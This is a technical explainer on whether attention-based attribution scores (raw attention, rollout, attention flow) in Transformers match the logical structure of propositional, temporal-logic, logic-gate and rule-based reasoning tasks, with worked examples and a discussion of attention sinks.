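# Testing attention-based attribution on logical reasoning in Transformers

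## Attention, attribution and why logic problems are used as a test

Attention-based attribution estimates how much each piece of a Transformer's input influenced its output. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. As it processes a text, it computes attention weights, numbers that determine how much information each part of the text passes to every other part. The method combines these weights into one score for each piece of input, and researchers usually show the scores as a heat map over the text.

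It is hard to tell whether such scores can be trusted on ordinary text, because nobody knows for certain which words should have mattered. With a logical formula or a set of rules, we can often work out which parts affect the answer and compare the scores with them. Whether the scores match the logic of the problem is a separate question from whether they match what the model did.

### Inside a Transformer

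*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The model first splits its input into tokens. In English text these are mostly whole words or fragments of words (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). In a logical formula each variable, connective and bracket can be a separate token, so "b|(a&!a)", which means "b, or both a and not a", has eight. The model replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the original design) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer then rewrites all of the resulting vectors, one per position.

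Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position the model computes three new ones by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$, divides by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, and passes the results through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1:

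$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The new information for position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. If the scaled dot products for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never gives exactly zero weight to a token the model is allowed to attend to, so a low weight can only mark a token as unimportant relative to the others or to some threshold.

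A head is one such calculation, with its own matrices. The original model ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, joined their outputs and multiplied the result by one more matrix. The layer then adds this result to the vector already at the position. This addition, called the residual connection, carries the position's earlier content forward even when every head attends to other positions. The feed-forward block, a small network with its own residual connection, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The original model stacked six such layers on the input side and six on the output side.

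Attention is the only place in this design where information moves from one position to another, which is the main reason to expect its weights to reveal something about influence. But the weights are an incomplete measure of it. A token can receive a large weight and contribute little if its value vector is close to zero. From the second layer on, a head attends to positions whose vectors already mix information from many tokens, so a large weight on the position of "b" is not simply a weight on "b". Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) make this point about their own method in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, and also acknowledge that residual connections and feed-forward blocks help determine the output.

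Transformers come in three arrangements, which differ in who may attend to whom:

- In an encoder-only model, such as BERT, every position can attend to every other. These models often serve for classification, for instance to label a statement true or false.
- In a decoder-only model, such as the GPT series, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next.
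- In an encoder-decoder model, the original arrangement, an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder writes the output. The decoder has an extra attention step in each layer, with queries from the decoder and keys and values from the encoder's final vectors.

The arrangement matters for attribution because it determines the routes by which an input token can affect the output. In a long answer, it also matters which output token a score is meant to explain, because the tokens that affect the first value in an assignment may differ from those that affect the last.

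### Attribution, faithful and plausible

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as the narrow problem of dividing a single prediction into contributions from individual input features. For a Transformer, the features are usually tokens, so each token gets one attribution score. Explanation is a broader notion that also includes rules, examples and counterfactuals. A causal effect is the change in the prediction that would result from intervening on a feature, and an attribution score may or may not agree with it.

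A Transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ heads produces $L \times H \times T^2$ attention weights for an input of $T$ tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that for the language model LLaMA, an input of 100 tokens yields millions of them. Attribution methods therefore have to condense the weights into one score per token. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, while attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much can flow from a token to the output. Any such method requires choices, such as whether to average the heads and how to count the residual connection.

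Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this sort. Their survey covers other families of methods, but it cites a result that is relevant to attribution in general. Krishna and colleagues ran six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Agreement with another method is therefore a poor check on a new one.

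Attribution scores can be judged by two standards that authors often confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An interpretation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can be either one without the other.

A model can do well on one set of logic problems and poorly on another that uses the same rules of inference. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. They generated problems by two procedures. The first drew facts and rules at random and then computed the answer, while the second assigned the answers and then drew facts and rules to fit. After training on problems from the first procedure, BERT correctly answered 95.5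 percent of new problems from that procedure whose proofs took six steps, but only 57.3 percent of six-step problems from the second.

Part of the cause was a shortcut based on the number of rules. Adding rules can only make more statements provable, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". In the first set of problems, 92.7 percent of those with 80 rules had that answer. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the proportions so that the number of rules no longer predicted the answer, the same BERT's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5 to 88.3 percent. The drop shows that the model had been using the number of rules, but it was small enough to show that the model also used much else. Zhang and colleagues suspect there are many subtler statistical cues, too many for anyone to list in full. The finding concerns one model trained on synthetic problems and does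 not settle how later language models answer such questions.

In a purer version of the shortcut, a model is given a problem with 80 rules, two of which prove the statement, and answers "true" only because the list is long. A heat map that highlights those two rules would be plausible, since it would look right to a logician, but unfaithful. A faithful heat map would spread the credit roughly evenly over all 80 rules, and most readers would take it for noise.

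For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with human judgements or human-provided labels, since these reflect what the model should have done. They also doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, and ask for measures of how faithful a method is, on which models and for which inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

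### The tasks

**Satisfying assignments.** The input is a formula of propositional logic, built from variables and connectives such as "not", "and" and "or". The model has to set the variables to true or false so that the formula is true. Metzger and colleagues use $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$ as an example. The part in brackets is false whatever $a$ is, so $b$ must be true and $a$ can be either.

**Traces for temporal logic.** Linear-time temporal logic adds operators such as "next" and "until" to propositional logic, and engineers use it to specify how a system should behave over time. A solution to a formula is a trace, an infinite sequence of what holds at each step, written as a finite beginning followed by a loop. For example, $\bigcirc(a \land \bigcirc \neg a)$, where the circle means "next", requires $a$ to be true at the second step and false at the third, and leaves everything else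 open. In *Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks*, Hahn, Kreber and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer to write such traces, using examples from a conventional solver. Its traces often differed from the solver's, yet most of them were correct. A formula can have many correct traces, so matching the solver's is the wrong test of correctness.

**Logic gates.** *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) introduced a family of artificial datasets called ANDOR, and *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) extended it. Each input is a short row of values. Groups of these values feed into AND, OR or XOR gates, and a top-level gate combines the results into a single output. XOR here is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, whereas the usual definition for three or more inputs is that an odd number are true. Some datasets include extra values that carry no information, as a reference point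 for the scores. All the values in a row are independent of one another.

In one type of problem, the model must decide whether a statement is true or false from given facts and rules. BERT solved this task partly through shortcuts. The problems of Zhang and colleagues use a fixed template and adjectives whose meanings don't matter, with facts such as "Alice is happy" and rules such as "if happy and calm, then kind". Each problem has between 5 and 30 adjectives, and proofs take up to six steps. A similar dataset, ProofWriter, includes a proof tree for each answer, which shows which of the given statements the proof needs. Hou and colleagues use it with LLaMA. They also give GPT-2 the simpler task of finding the $k$-th smallest of 16 numbers, where the solution steps are equally clear because the model can pick out the $k$ smallest and then take the largest of those.

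### What logic can and cannot settle

In these tasks, the relevance of each input can be calculated. People can disagree about whether "wooden" or "slow" should have counted for more in the verdict on a film review, but trying every combination of values shows that $a$ cannot affect the truth of $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$. The same check is practical for other small problems. "Relevant" still needs a definition, since two inputs may each suffice without the other, but under a fixed definition the answer doesn't depend on who is judging.

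Logic can determine which rules are relevant to a problem, but the model may have solved it another way. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained one BERT model and set the parameters of another by hand so that it carries out a textbook proof procedure, deriving new facts layer by layer. The hand-built model solves every problem of up to ten steps. The two models have the same architecture and nearly always give the same answer on problems like those in the training set. The relevant rules are also the same for both, but a faithful attribution score should differ between them, because the hand-built model derives its answer from those rules while the trained model relies partly on the number of rules.

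A proof is a better standard than a reader's intuition, but it is still the kind of label Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. If the scores highlight the proof, the model may have followed it, or the method may produce plausible heat maps whether or not the model did. If the scores highlight an irrelevant token, either the method has failed or the model used that token, in which case the heat map is accurate even though it looks wrong. Distinguishing these cases takes evidence about the model as well as the problem.

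The evidence starts with mathematical results about the properties a score has by construction, whatever the model has learned. Heat maps on single formulas let a reader check by eye whether the high scores fall on the parts that matter logically. Removing tokens tests faithfulness by checking whether the output depends on them, but a formula with a piece missing may be unlike anything the model met in training. Logic gates have few enough inputs to test exhaustively, which rules out choosing only flattering examples. Comparison with known proofs and solution steps extends the check to reasoning in several stages. It can show that attention patterns contain information about the proof, but not that the model relied on it. To test that reliance, researchers intervene inside the model. Hou and colleagues removed attention heads that their analysis had singled out and found that accuracy dropped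 significantly.

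## Which parts of a logical problem matter

An OR gate with two true inputs outputs true, and either input alone would have been enough. One could call both inputs relevant, or only one, or neither, since changing just one doesn't change the output. Until we define relevance, we can't say whether an attribution score for this gate is right or wrong.

### Minimal sufficient sets

Fix the values of some inputs and let the others vary freely. If the output stays the same in every case, the fixed inputs form a sufficient set for that output. All the inputs together are always sufficient, so the informative sets are the minimal ones, from which no input can be dropped. Write $\kappa$ for the function from inputs to output and $v$ for the actual input. A set $S$ of positions is sufficient if

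$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)$$

and it is minimal if the condition fails as soon as we remove any one member.

An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) give these definitions in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* and illustrate them with a function of four inputs. It outputs 1 if inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, or inputs 1 and 4, or inputs 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. For the values (0, 1, 0, 0), the output is 0 and the minimal sufficient sets are {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Input 1 is therefore necessary, while inputs 3 and 4 are relevant but not necessary, since either is sufficient together with input 1. Input 2 is irrelevant here, although it appears in the function's definition.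 It is necessary for the values (1, 1, 0, 0), so relevance has to be worked out separately for each set of input values.

In *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, Schwenke and Atzmueller define two standards for scores on their logic-gate datasets. $R_{min}$ contains the smallest sufficient sets of inputs. $R_{max}$ contains the sufficient sets in which every input carries some information relevant to the output, and the largest set contains all such inputs. For an OR gate with two true inputs, $R_{min}$ consists of two sets with one input each, and the largest set in $R_{max}$ contains both inputs.

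How to test a method depends on whether it aims to find a minimal set or the union. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* gives the example of a test that deletes the highest-scoring inputs and treats a sharp drop in accuracy as a sign that the scores are correct. If a method gives high scores only to a minimal set, redundant inputs remain after the deletion, so accuracy falls slowly even though the scores are correct.

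Having the fewest members is also a stricter condition than being minimal. In $a \lor (b \land c)$ with all three variables true, both $\{a\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ are minimal, since neither can lose a member, but only $\{a\}$ is in $R_{min}$. Huang and colleagues' definition counts $b$ and $c$ as relevant, and they belong to the union, but a test based on $R_{min}$ would not require a method to score them highly.

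### Abductive explanations

Logic-based explainability uses automated reasoning tools to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. Researchers in this field call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the model's output, and the hypotheses are statements of the form "input $i$ has value $v_i$".

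*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) brought the idea to machine learning and gave a simple way to find one such set. The method starts with all the inputs and goes through them one at a time, dropping an input if the rest still guarantee the output. This takes one check per input, and a different order may produce a different set. Finding a set with the fewest inputs can take exponentially many checks. The gate datasets have only eight or twelve inputs, so either kind of set is easy to find by trying every possibility.

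The theory of Boolean functions has an older term for this, "prime implicant", which is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees a formula is true but no longer does so if any condition is dropped. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives the example $(x_1 \land x_2 \land x_3) \lor (x_1 \land x_2 \land \neg x_3)$. Its prime implicant is $x_1 \land x_2$, because the formula is true whenever both are true, regardless of $x_3$. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes a prime implicant as a property of the whole function, and an abductive explanation as a prime implicant that holds for the given input. For example, $x_1 \lor x_2$ has the prime implicants $x_1$ and $x_2$, but if only $x_1$ is true, only $x_1$ explains the output.

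In this literature, $\kappa$ is the function that the model computes, which may differ from the correct answer to the problem. The two match if the model is right on every possible input. Schwenke and Atzmueller rely on this when they focus on models with perfect test accuracy, arguing that a model that has fully learned the task must use one of the sufficient sets. Their definition of relevant information also covers statistical regularities, such as the number of rules in the problems BERT was trained on. They generate every combination of inputs and balance the two outputs in training to minimize these regularities.

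A model with perfect accuracy need not use a *minimal* set, though. Marques-Silva describes a neural network that implements an OR gate by computing $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 0.5,\ 0)$ and outputting 1 if the result is positive. When both inputs are 1, the result is 1.5, and changing either input to 0 would lower it to 0.5, which is still positive. Each minimal sufficient set contains only one input, but the network adds both with equal weight, so a faithful score would presumably credit them equally.

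In a more striking case, Marques-Silva's decision tree for a board game tests five features to reach its answer for one input, although two of them guarantee that answer whatever the other three are. Those three are irrelevant by the definition above, even though the tree tests them.

### AND, OR and XOR

The table gives the minimal sufficient sets for each gate. XOR is defined as true when exactly one input is true. The last column gives the smallest changes that would reverse the output, which Marques-Silva calls contrastive explanations.

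| Gate and output | Minimal sufficient sets | Irrelevant inputs | Smallest changes that reverse the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, true | all inputs together | none | any one input |
| AND, false | each false input alone | the true inputs | all false inputs together |
| OR, true | each true input alone | the false inputs | all true inputs together |
| OR, false | all inputs together | none | any one input |
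| XOR, true | all inputs together | none | any one input |
| XOR, false, no input true | all inputs together | none | any one input |
| XOR, false, two or more inputs true | any two true inputs | the false inputs | all true inputs but one |

When an AND is true, every input is necessary, so a score that ranks any of them below an irrelevant input elsewhere in the row is wrong by this standard. When an OR is true, any one true input is sufficient. A method can put all the weight on one true input or spread it over several, and neither choice is logically better.

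When XOR is false, which inputs matter depends on how many are true. If none are true, they all matter, since changing any one would make the output true. If two are true, the others don't matter. Under the usual definition, where XOR is true when an odd number of inputs are true, every input would always matter, so the expected heat map for a three-input XOR depends on which definition the dataset uses.

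Redundancy also affects how to interpret disagreement between methods, such as the low rank correlations that Krishna and colleagues found. Marques-Silva suggests that differing explanations may be different abductive explanations of the same output. Two methods that each highlight a different true input of an OR gate can both be right in this sense. This defence doesn't work for an AND gate that outputs true, which has only one minimal sufficient set, or for a method whose highlighted inputs are not sufficient.

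Marques-Silva reports a theorem that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of changes that reverses the output. The two approaches therefore agree on which inputs are relevant. However, changing only one input at a time can miss relevant inputs. If an OR gate has three true inputs, all three are relevant, but the output changes only when all of them become false.

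Some scoring methods conflict with this notion of irrelevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares it with Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all orders in which inputs can be added. The paper uses Occam's razor to justify leaving irrelevant inputs out of explanations, since any sufficient set that contains an irrelevant input also contains a smaller sufficient set without it.

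### One formula and two questions

The gates receive truth values as inputs, but a model that has to find a satisfying assignment receives the formula and outputs truth values. We therefore have to ask separately whether a variable's value matters and whether a token in the formula matters.

The value of $a$ never matters in $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$, so the only minimal sufficient set is $\{b\}$, whether $b$ is true or false.

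It is harder to say which tokens matter. Suppose the task is to give any assignment that makes the formula true. Someone who reads "b or", and knows that the "or" joins $b$ to the rest of the formula, can answer "$b$ is true" without reading further, because that answer is correct whatever the rest contains. Hahn and colleagues accept such short answers in their propositional dataset, where an assignment can omit any variable whose value is arbitrary. For example, their answer for $(c \lor e) \lor (\neg a \leftrightarrow \neg b)$ is just "$c$ is true".

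Now suppose the question is whether $b$ *has to* be true. That depends on what is in the brackets, and a change to a single token there can reverse the answer:

- Without the negation sign, the formula is $b \lor (a \land a)$, and making $a$ true satisfies it without $b$.
- With $c$ in place of the second $a$, it is $b \lor (a \land \neg c)$, and making $a$ true and $c$ false satisfies it without $b$.
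- With "or" in place of "and", it is $b \lor (a \lor \neg a)$, which is true under every assignment.

In all three variants, "$b$ is true" remains a correct assignment, but $b$ no longer has to be true. Replacing both $a$'s with $c$ makes no difference, so these two tokens matter because they name the same variable. Low heat map scores for them fit the task of finding an assignment, while high scores fit the task of proving that $b$ must be true. Both tasks can have the same correct output, "$b$ is true".

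Even for a fixed formula, the relevant tokens depend on which outputs we count as right. Hahn and colleagues produced their training answers by taking a minimal part of an assignment that already contradicts the negation of the formula, which amounts to an abductive explanation of why the formula is true. For $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$ that gives "$b$ is true". For $b \lor (a \lor \neg a)$ no variable needs a value, so a minimal answer would leave out $b$. A model can ignore the bracketed part if it only has to produce correct assignments, but it needs that part to reproduce minimal ones, because the bracketed part determines whether $b$ belongs in the answer.

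### Two proofs and a distractor

A problem with facts and rules can have several correct solutions too. Consider five statements:

- Alice is happy.
- If happy, then kind.
- If happy, then calm.
- If calm, then kind.
- If tired, then kind.

The question is whether Alice is kind. A direct proof uses the fact that she is happy and the rule from happy to kind. A longer proof starts from the same fact but uses two rules, one from happy to calm and one from calm to kind. The rule about being tired is a distractor. It has the right conclusion, but nothing in the list implies that Alice is tired.

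If we treat each statement as an input that can be present or absent, the two proofs are the two minimal sufficient sets. We get the same result using minimal unsatisfiable subsets, a standard notion in logic that Marques-Silva covers. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a group of statements that contradicts some fixed background, but no longer does if any statement is removed. If the background is "Alice is not kind", these subsets are exactly the two proofs.

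This problem has no single correct set of premises. $R_{min}$ contains only the direct proof, which has two premises where the other proof has three. Using $R_{min}$ as the answer key would penalise a faithful heat map of a model that reasoned by way of "calm". Using the union of the two proofs, which has four statements, would penalise a faithful heat map of any model that followed just one proof. Only "Alice is happy" is necessary, and it proves nothing about kindness on its own.

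A fairer check accepts either complete proof but rejects mixtures of the two. For example, a heat map might highlight "Alice is happy" and "if calm, then kind". Both statements are relevant, but together they don't prove the conclusion because the step from happy to calm is missing.

Removing one statement at a time doesn't show which statements are relevant either. Of the five, only "Alice is happy" makes the conclusion unprovable when it alone is missing. Huang and colleagues show that an input is necessary exactly when all the others together are not sufficient, so a single removal tests only for necessity. Deciding whether an input is relevant can require a search through many combinations. Huang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even for functions whose output can never fall when an input rises, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. One can check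 every combination of five statements by hand, but this becomes impractical with dozens of rules.

Suppose instead that the question is whether Alice is tired. Nothing in the list proves that she is, so the correct answer in the task that Zhang and colleagues gave BERT is "false". Removing statements can't make it provable, so the answer stays the same whichever of the five are present. By the definition, the empty set is therefore sufficient and every statement is irrelevant. Yet to be sure of the answer, one must check the whole list for a fact or rule that would make Alice tired. As with $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$, the tokens one must read to rule something out may not appear in a minimal explanation of the answer, and it is unclear what a good heat map would highlight.

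### Three meanings of "unimportant"

When a study describes a token as unimportant, it may mean that the token is logically irrelevant, that it has no effect on the model's output, or that it received a low attribution score. Logical irrelevance depends on the problem and the question. Whether a token affects the output depends on the model, what replaces the token, and whether other tokens change at the same time. Whether a score counts as low depends on the attribution method and the chosen threshold.

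These properties often do not occur together. The distractor about being tired is logically irrelevant, but removing it reduces the number of rules, which could change the answer of a model that relies on that number. The rule from happy to kind is relevant, but a model that can also use the longer proof may give the same answer without it.

A low score is ambiguous in itself. Schwenke and Atzmueller assume that an input with a lower score than another may have less information about the output, none, or even information that points the other way. In their later paper, they say it is unclear whether a score of 0 marks an uninformative input, so they compare scores with those of the extra values that carry no information.

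Metzger and colleagues call the tokens for $a$ in $b \lor (a \land \neg a)$ unimportant because their attention flow is low. They correctly observe that the value of $a$ has no impact on the formula's truth value, but this doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the tokens. Testing that would require changing the tokens and running the model again.

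## How attention weights become token scores

Metzger and colleagues used attention flow, but this is only one way to turn attention weights into token scores, and a different method can rank a different token highest.

### Raw attention

The simplest score uses a single layer. We average the attention weights over the $H$ heads of layer $\ell$:

$$A^{(\ell)}_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ij}$$

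Row $i$ of this matrix lists the attention that position $i$ gives to each position, and the entries in the row still sum to 1. The raw attention score of token $j$ is the entry for $j$ in the row of the output position, usually in the last layer. In a classifier, the output position often belongs to an extra token whose final vector the model uses to choose the class. In a decoder-only model, it is the position of the last token so far, whose final vector the model uses to predict the next token.

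Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed that raw attention can reveal little. They trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key", and "cabinets" is a distraction. In the examples they plotted, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They attribute this to the mixing of information in the lower layers, so scoring the input tokens requires tracing the weights back through those layers.

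### Attention rollout

Rollout treats attention weights as proportions. If position 2 gives 0.3 of its attention to position 1, then 0.3 of the new content at position 2 counts as coming from position 1. Tracing that content back through another layer means multiplying by another weight. Each path from an input token to the output position therefore contributes the product of the weights along it, and the token's score is the sum over all paths. Multiplying the matrices gives this sum directly:

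$$R = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

The score of token $j$ for output position $t$ is $R_{tj}$, and the scores for one output position sum to 1.

This version ignores the residual connection. If $V$ holds the vectors entering a layer, Abnar and Zuidema approximate the vectors leaving it by $V + AV$, or $(A + I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Halving the sum makes the rows add up to 1 again, so they replace each $A$ with

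$$\hat{A} = 0.5A + 0.5I.$$

This correction assumes that old and new content count equally in every layer of every model.

### Attention flow

For attention flow, the weights are the capacities of pipes. The network consists of:

- **Vertices:** one for each position at the input and after every layer, so $T$ tokens and $L$ layers give $T(L+1)$ vertices.
- **Edges:** one from each position to every position that can attend to it in the next layer.
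- **Capacities:** the edge from $j$ to $i$ in layer $\ell$ can carry at most $A^{(\ell)}_{ij}$, or $\hat{A}^{(\ell)}_{ij}$ with the residual correction.
- **Source:** the input token to be scored.
- **Sink:** the output position after the last layer.

A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity, and the amount entering each vertex between the source and the sink equals the amount leaving it. The token's score is the largest total that can reach the sink. A path can carry only as much as the lowest-capacity edge on it allows, and paths that share an edge share its capacity. Abnar and Zuidema solve this problem separately for each token, so the scores don't have to sum to 1.

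Flow takes much more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, computation grows with the square of the number of tokens for rollout and with the fourth power for flow. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) timed both on questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Rollout took 0.1 milliseconds to score every token of a prompt, while flow took about 73 seconds. For large models, Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the network by skipping or averaging layers, or by grouping tokens, though this is rarely necessary for short formulas.

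### A two-layer example

Take a model with two tokens and two layers, where position 2 is the output. Rows are receiving positions:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each token can reach the output through position 1 or position 2. For rollout, we multiply along each path and add:

- Token 1: $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.52$
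- Token 2: $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.48$

For flow, we take the smaller capacity on each path. Adding is safe here because a token's two paths share no edge:

- Token 1: $\min(0.8, 0.3) + \min(0.4, 0.7) = 0.7$
- Token 2: $\min(0.2, 0.3) + \min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.8$

Rollout ranks token 1 first, but flow ranks token 2 first. They differ because of token 1's path through position 1, where an edge with capacity 0.8 leads into one with capacity 0.3. The excess capacity raises token 1's rollout score but not its flow. If the first row of $A^{(1)}$ were (0.5, 0.5), token 1's flow would still be 0.7, but its rollout score would fall to 0.43.

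The residual correction changes the matrices to

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the same calculations now favour token 2 under both methods.

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Rollout, no residual correction | 0.52 | 0.48 |
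| Flow, no residual correction | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Rollout, with residual correction | 0.305 | 0.695 |
| Flow, with residual correction | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The correction raises token 2's score because it strengthens the path that stays at the output position, where token 2 sits. If token 1 were logically relevant and token 2 were not, only uncorrected rollout would rank them correctly, even though all five rows describe the same model on the same input. Whether the scores match the logic may therefore depend on a setting unrelated to the problem.

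Averaging the heads also affects the result. Metzger and colleagues gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "John is a good killer" with and without a smiling emoji. The emoji raised the probability of a positive classification from 0.01 to 0.59, yet its flow was low when they averaged over heads. Some heads, analysed alone, gave it a flow of 1.0. But a network for one head has to link that head to the head with the same number in the next layer. The model has no such link because it mixes the outputs of all heads after each layer, as Metzger and colleagues acknowledge.

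### Decoders and the number of routes

Because decoder positions cannot attend to later ones, early tokens have an advantage in both rollout and flow. In a two-layer example with three tokens and perfectly even attention, position 1 attends only to itself, position 2 gives 1/2 to each of the first two positions, and position 3 gives 1/3 to each of the three. For output position 3, the rollout scores of the three tokens are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and the flows are 1, 0.67 and 0.33. Token 1 scores highest despite the even attention because it can reach the output through all three positions, while token 3 can reach it only through its own.

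Abnar and Zuidema worked with an encoder and warned that both methods would favour initial tokens in a decoder. They recommended normalising by the receptive field, the set of positions that each position can attend to. Metzger and colleagues turned this into a precise requirement for flow, which they call positional independence. If every edge has the same capacity $c$, every token should score $c$, regardless of its position or the output token being explained.

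We can derive the required divisor. Suppose we want the score of token $m$ for the prediction of token $n$. The sink is the final vector at position $n-1$, from which the model predicts token $n$. Edges never lead backwards, so the flow can use only the $n-m$ positions from $m$ to $n-1$. Only $n-m$ useful edges therefore leave the source, so the flow is at most $c(n-m)$.

With at least two layers, the flow can reach this limit. We send $c$ from the source to each of the $n-m$ positions in the first layer, keep it there until the last layer, and then send it to the sink. These routes share no edges, so each can carry its full $c$. The maximum flow is therefore $c(n-m)$, so the divisor has to be $n-m$. Jin and colleagues prove the same result, writing the flow from source $s$ to output position $t$ as $c(t-s+1)$. Setting $s=m$ and $t=n-1$ gives $c(n-m)$.

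In the three-token example, the model is about to predict token 4, so the divisors are 3, 2 and 1, and each token's score becomes one third.

The formula that Metzger and colleagues print is different. They divide by

$$1 + (O - (n-m)) - m,$$

where $O$ appears to be the total number of output tokens. The two $m$'s cancel, which leaves $1 + O - n$. With six tokens in total, this divides every score for the prediction of token 4 by 3, when tokens 1, 2 and 3 need divisors of 3, 2 and 1. For the prediction of token 6 it divides by 1 and changes nothing. A divisor without $m$ cannot alter the ranking of tokens for a given prediction, so the printed formula doesn't achieve positional independence. It may be a misprint, and the code behind the heat maps may differ.

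Even the correct divisor guarantees equal scores only when all capacities are equal. With the residual correction, the flows in the three-token example are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.67, and dividing them gives 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67. The last token still scores highest because its content stays at the output position. Normalising can also make the first token's score too low. The attention weights into the output position sum to 1, so the first token's flow is at most 1 and its normalised score is at most $1/(n-1)$. After 100 tokens, this limit is 0.01, even if the model depends heavily on the first token.

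For an encoder-decoder model, Metzger and colleagues join the encoder and decoder networks. Edges run from the final encoder vertices to the vertices of every decoder layer, and their capacities are the encoder-decoder attention weights. The source is an input token in the encoder, and the sink is the decoder vector that predicts the chosen output token. With equal capacities, all input tokens have the same flow because every encoder position can attend to every other. Their satisfiability model reads the formula through an encoder, so the problem with the printed divisor shouldn't affect the ranking of the formula's tokens. It does matter for comparisons between tokens the model has already written.

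### Why first tokens score so high

Metzger and colleagues found that the first token had the largest flow whatever the input in two decoder-only models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT. They note that DialoGPT was trained on Reddit data, where many comments are very short, so extra attention to the first token might be useful. GPT-2 behaved the same way, so that can't be the whole explanation. Two other likely causes are the number of routes and the large share of attention that many language models give the first token, a pattern called an attention sink.

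Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this on 300 inputs drawn from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code, all cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11 of the model's 12, tokens in the second half of the input gave the first position 56 percent of their attention on average. They then changed parts of the model to find the cause:

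- Setting the first token's own vector to zero, while keeping its position vector, left 99.7 percent of the effect.
- Replacing the first position vector with the second left only 3 percent.
- Removing the query bias, a learned constant that GPT-2 adds to every query, left 45 percent.

The sink in GPT-2 thus depends on position rather than on which token comes first. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace it to the first layer's feed-forward block, which turns the first position vector into a vector with a few very large entries. These entries produce a key that matches the query bias, so every later position attends strongly to the first position. Models without query biases also have sinks, so the mechanism must vary between architectures.

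It is less clear why models learn sinks. A common explanation, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first token is always available. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token is a natural anchor because every later position can attend to it, while its own vector takes in nothing from other tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks help a model avoid mixing too much information between tokens.

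According to *BOS Summary* (2026), some researchers think attention to the sink does almost nothing, while others have argued more recently that the sink carries global information that shapes the output. A high score for the first token is unfaithful if the first view is correct, but may be partly right if the second is. In a decoder-only model, however, the vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so it can't contain anything about the rest of a formula.

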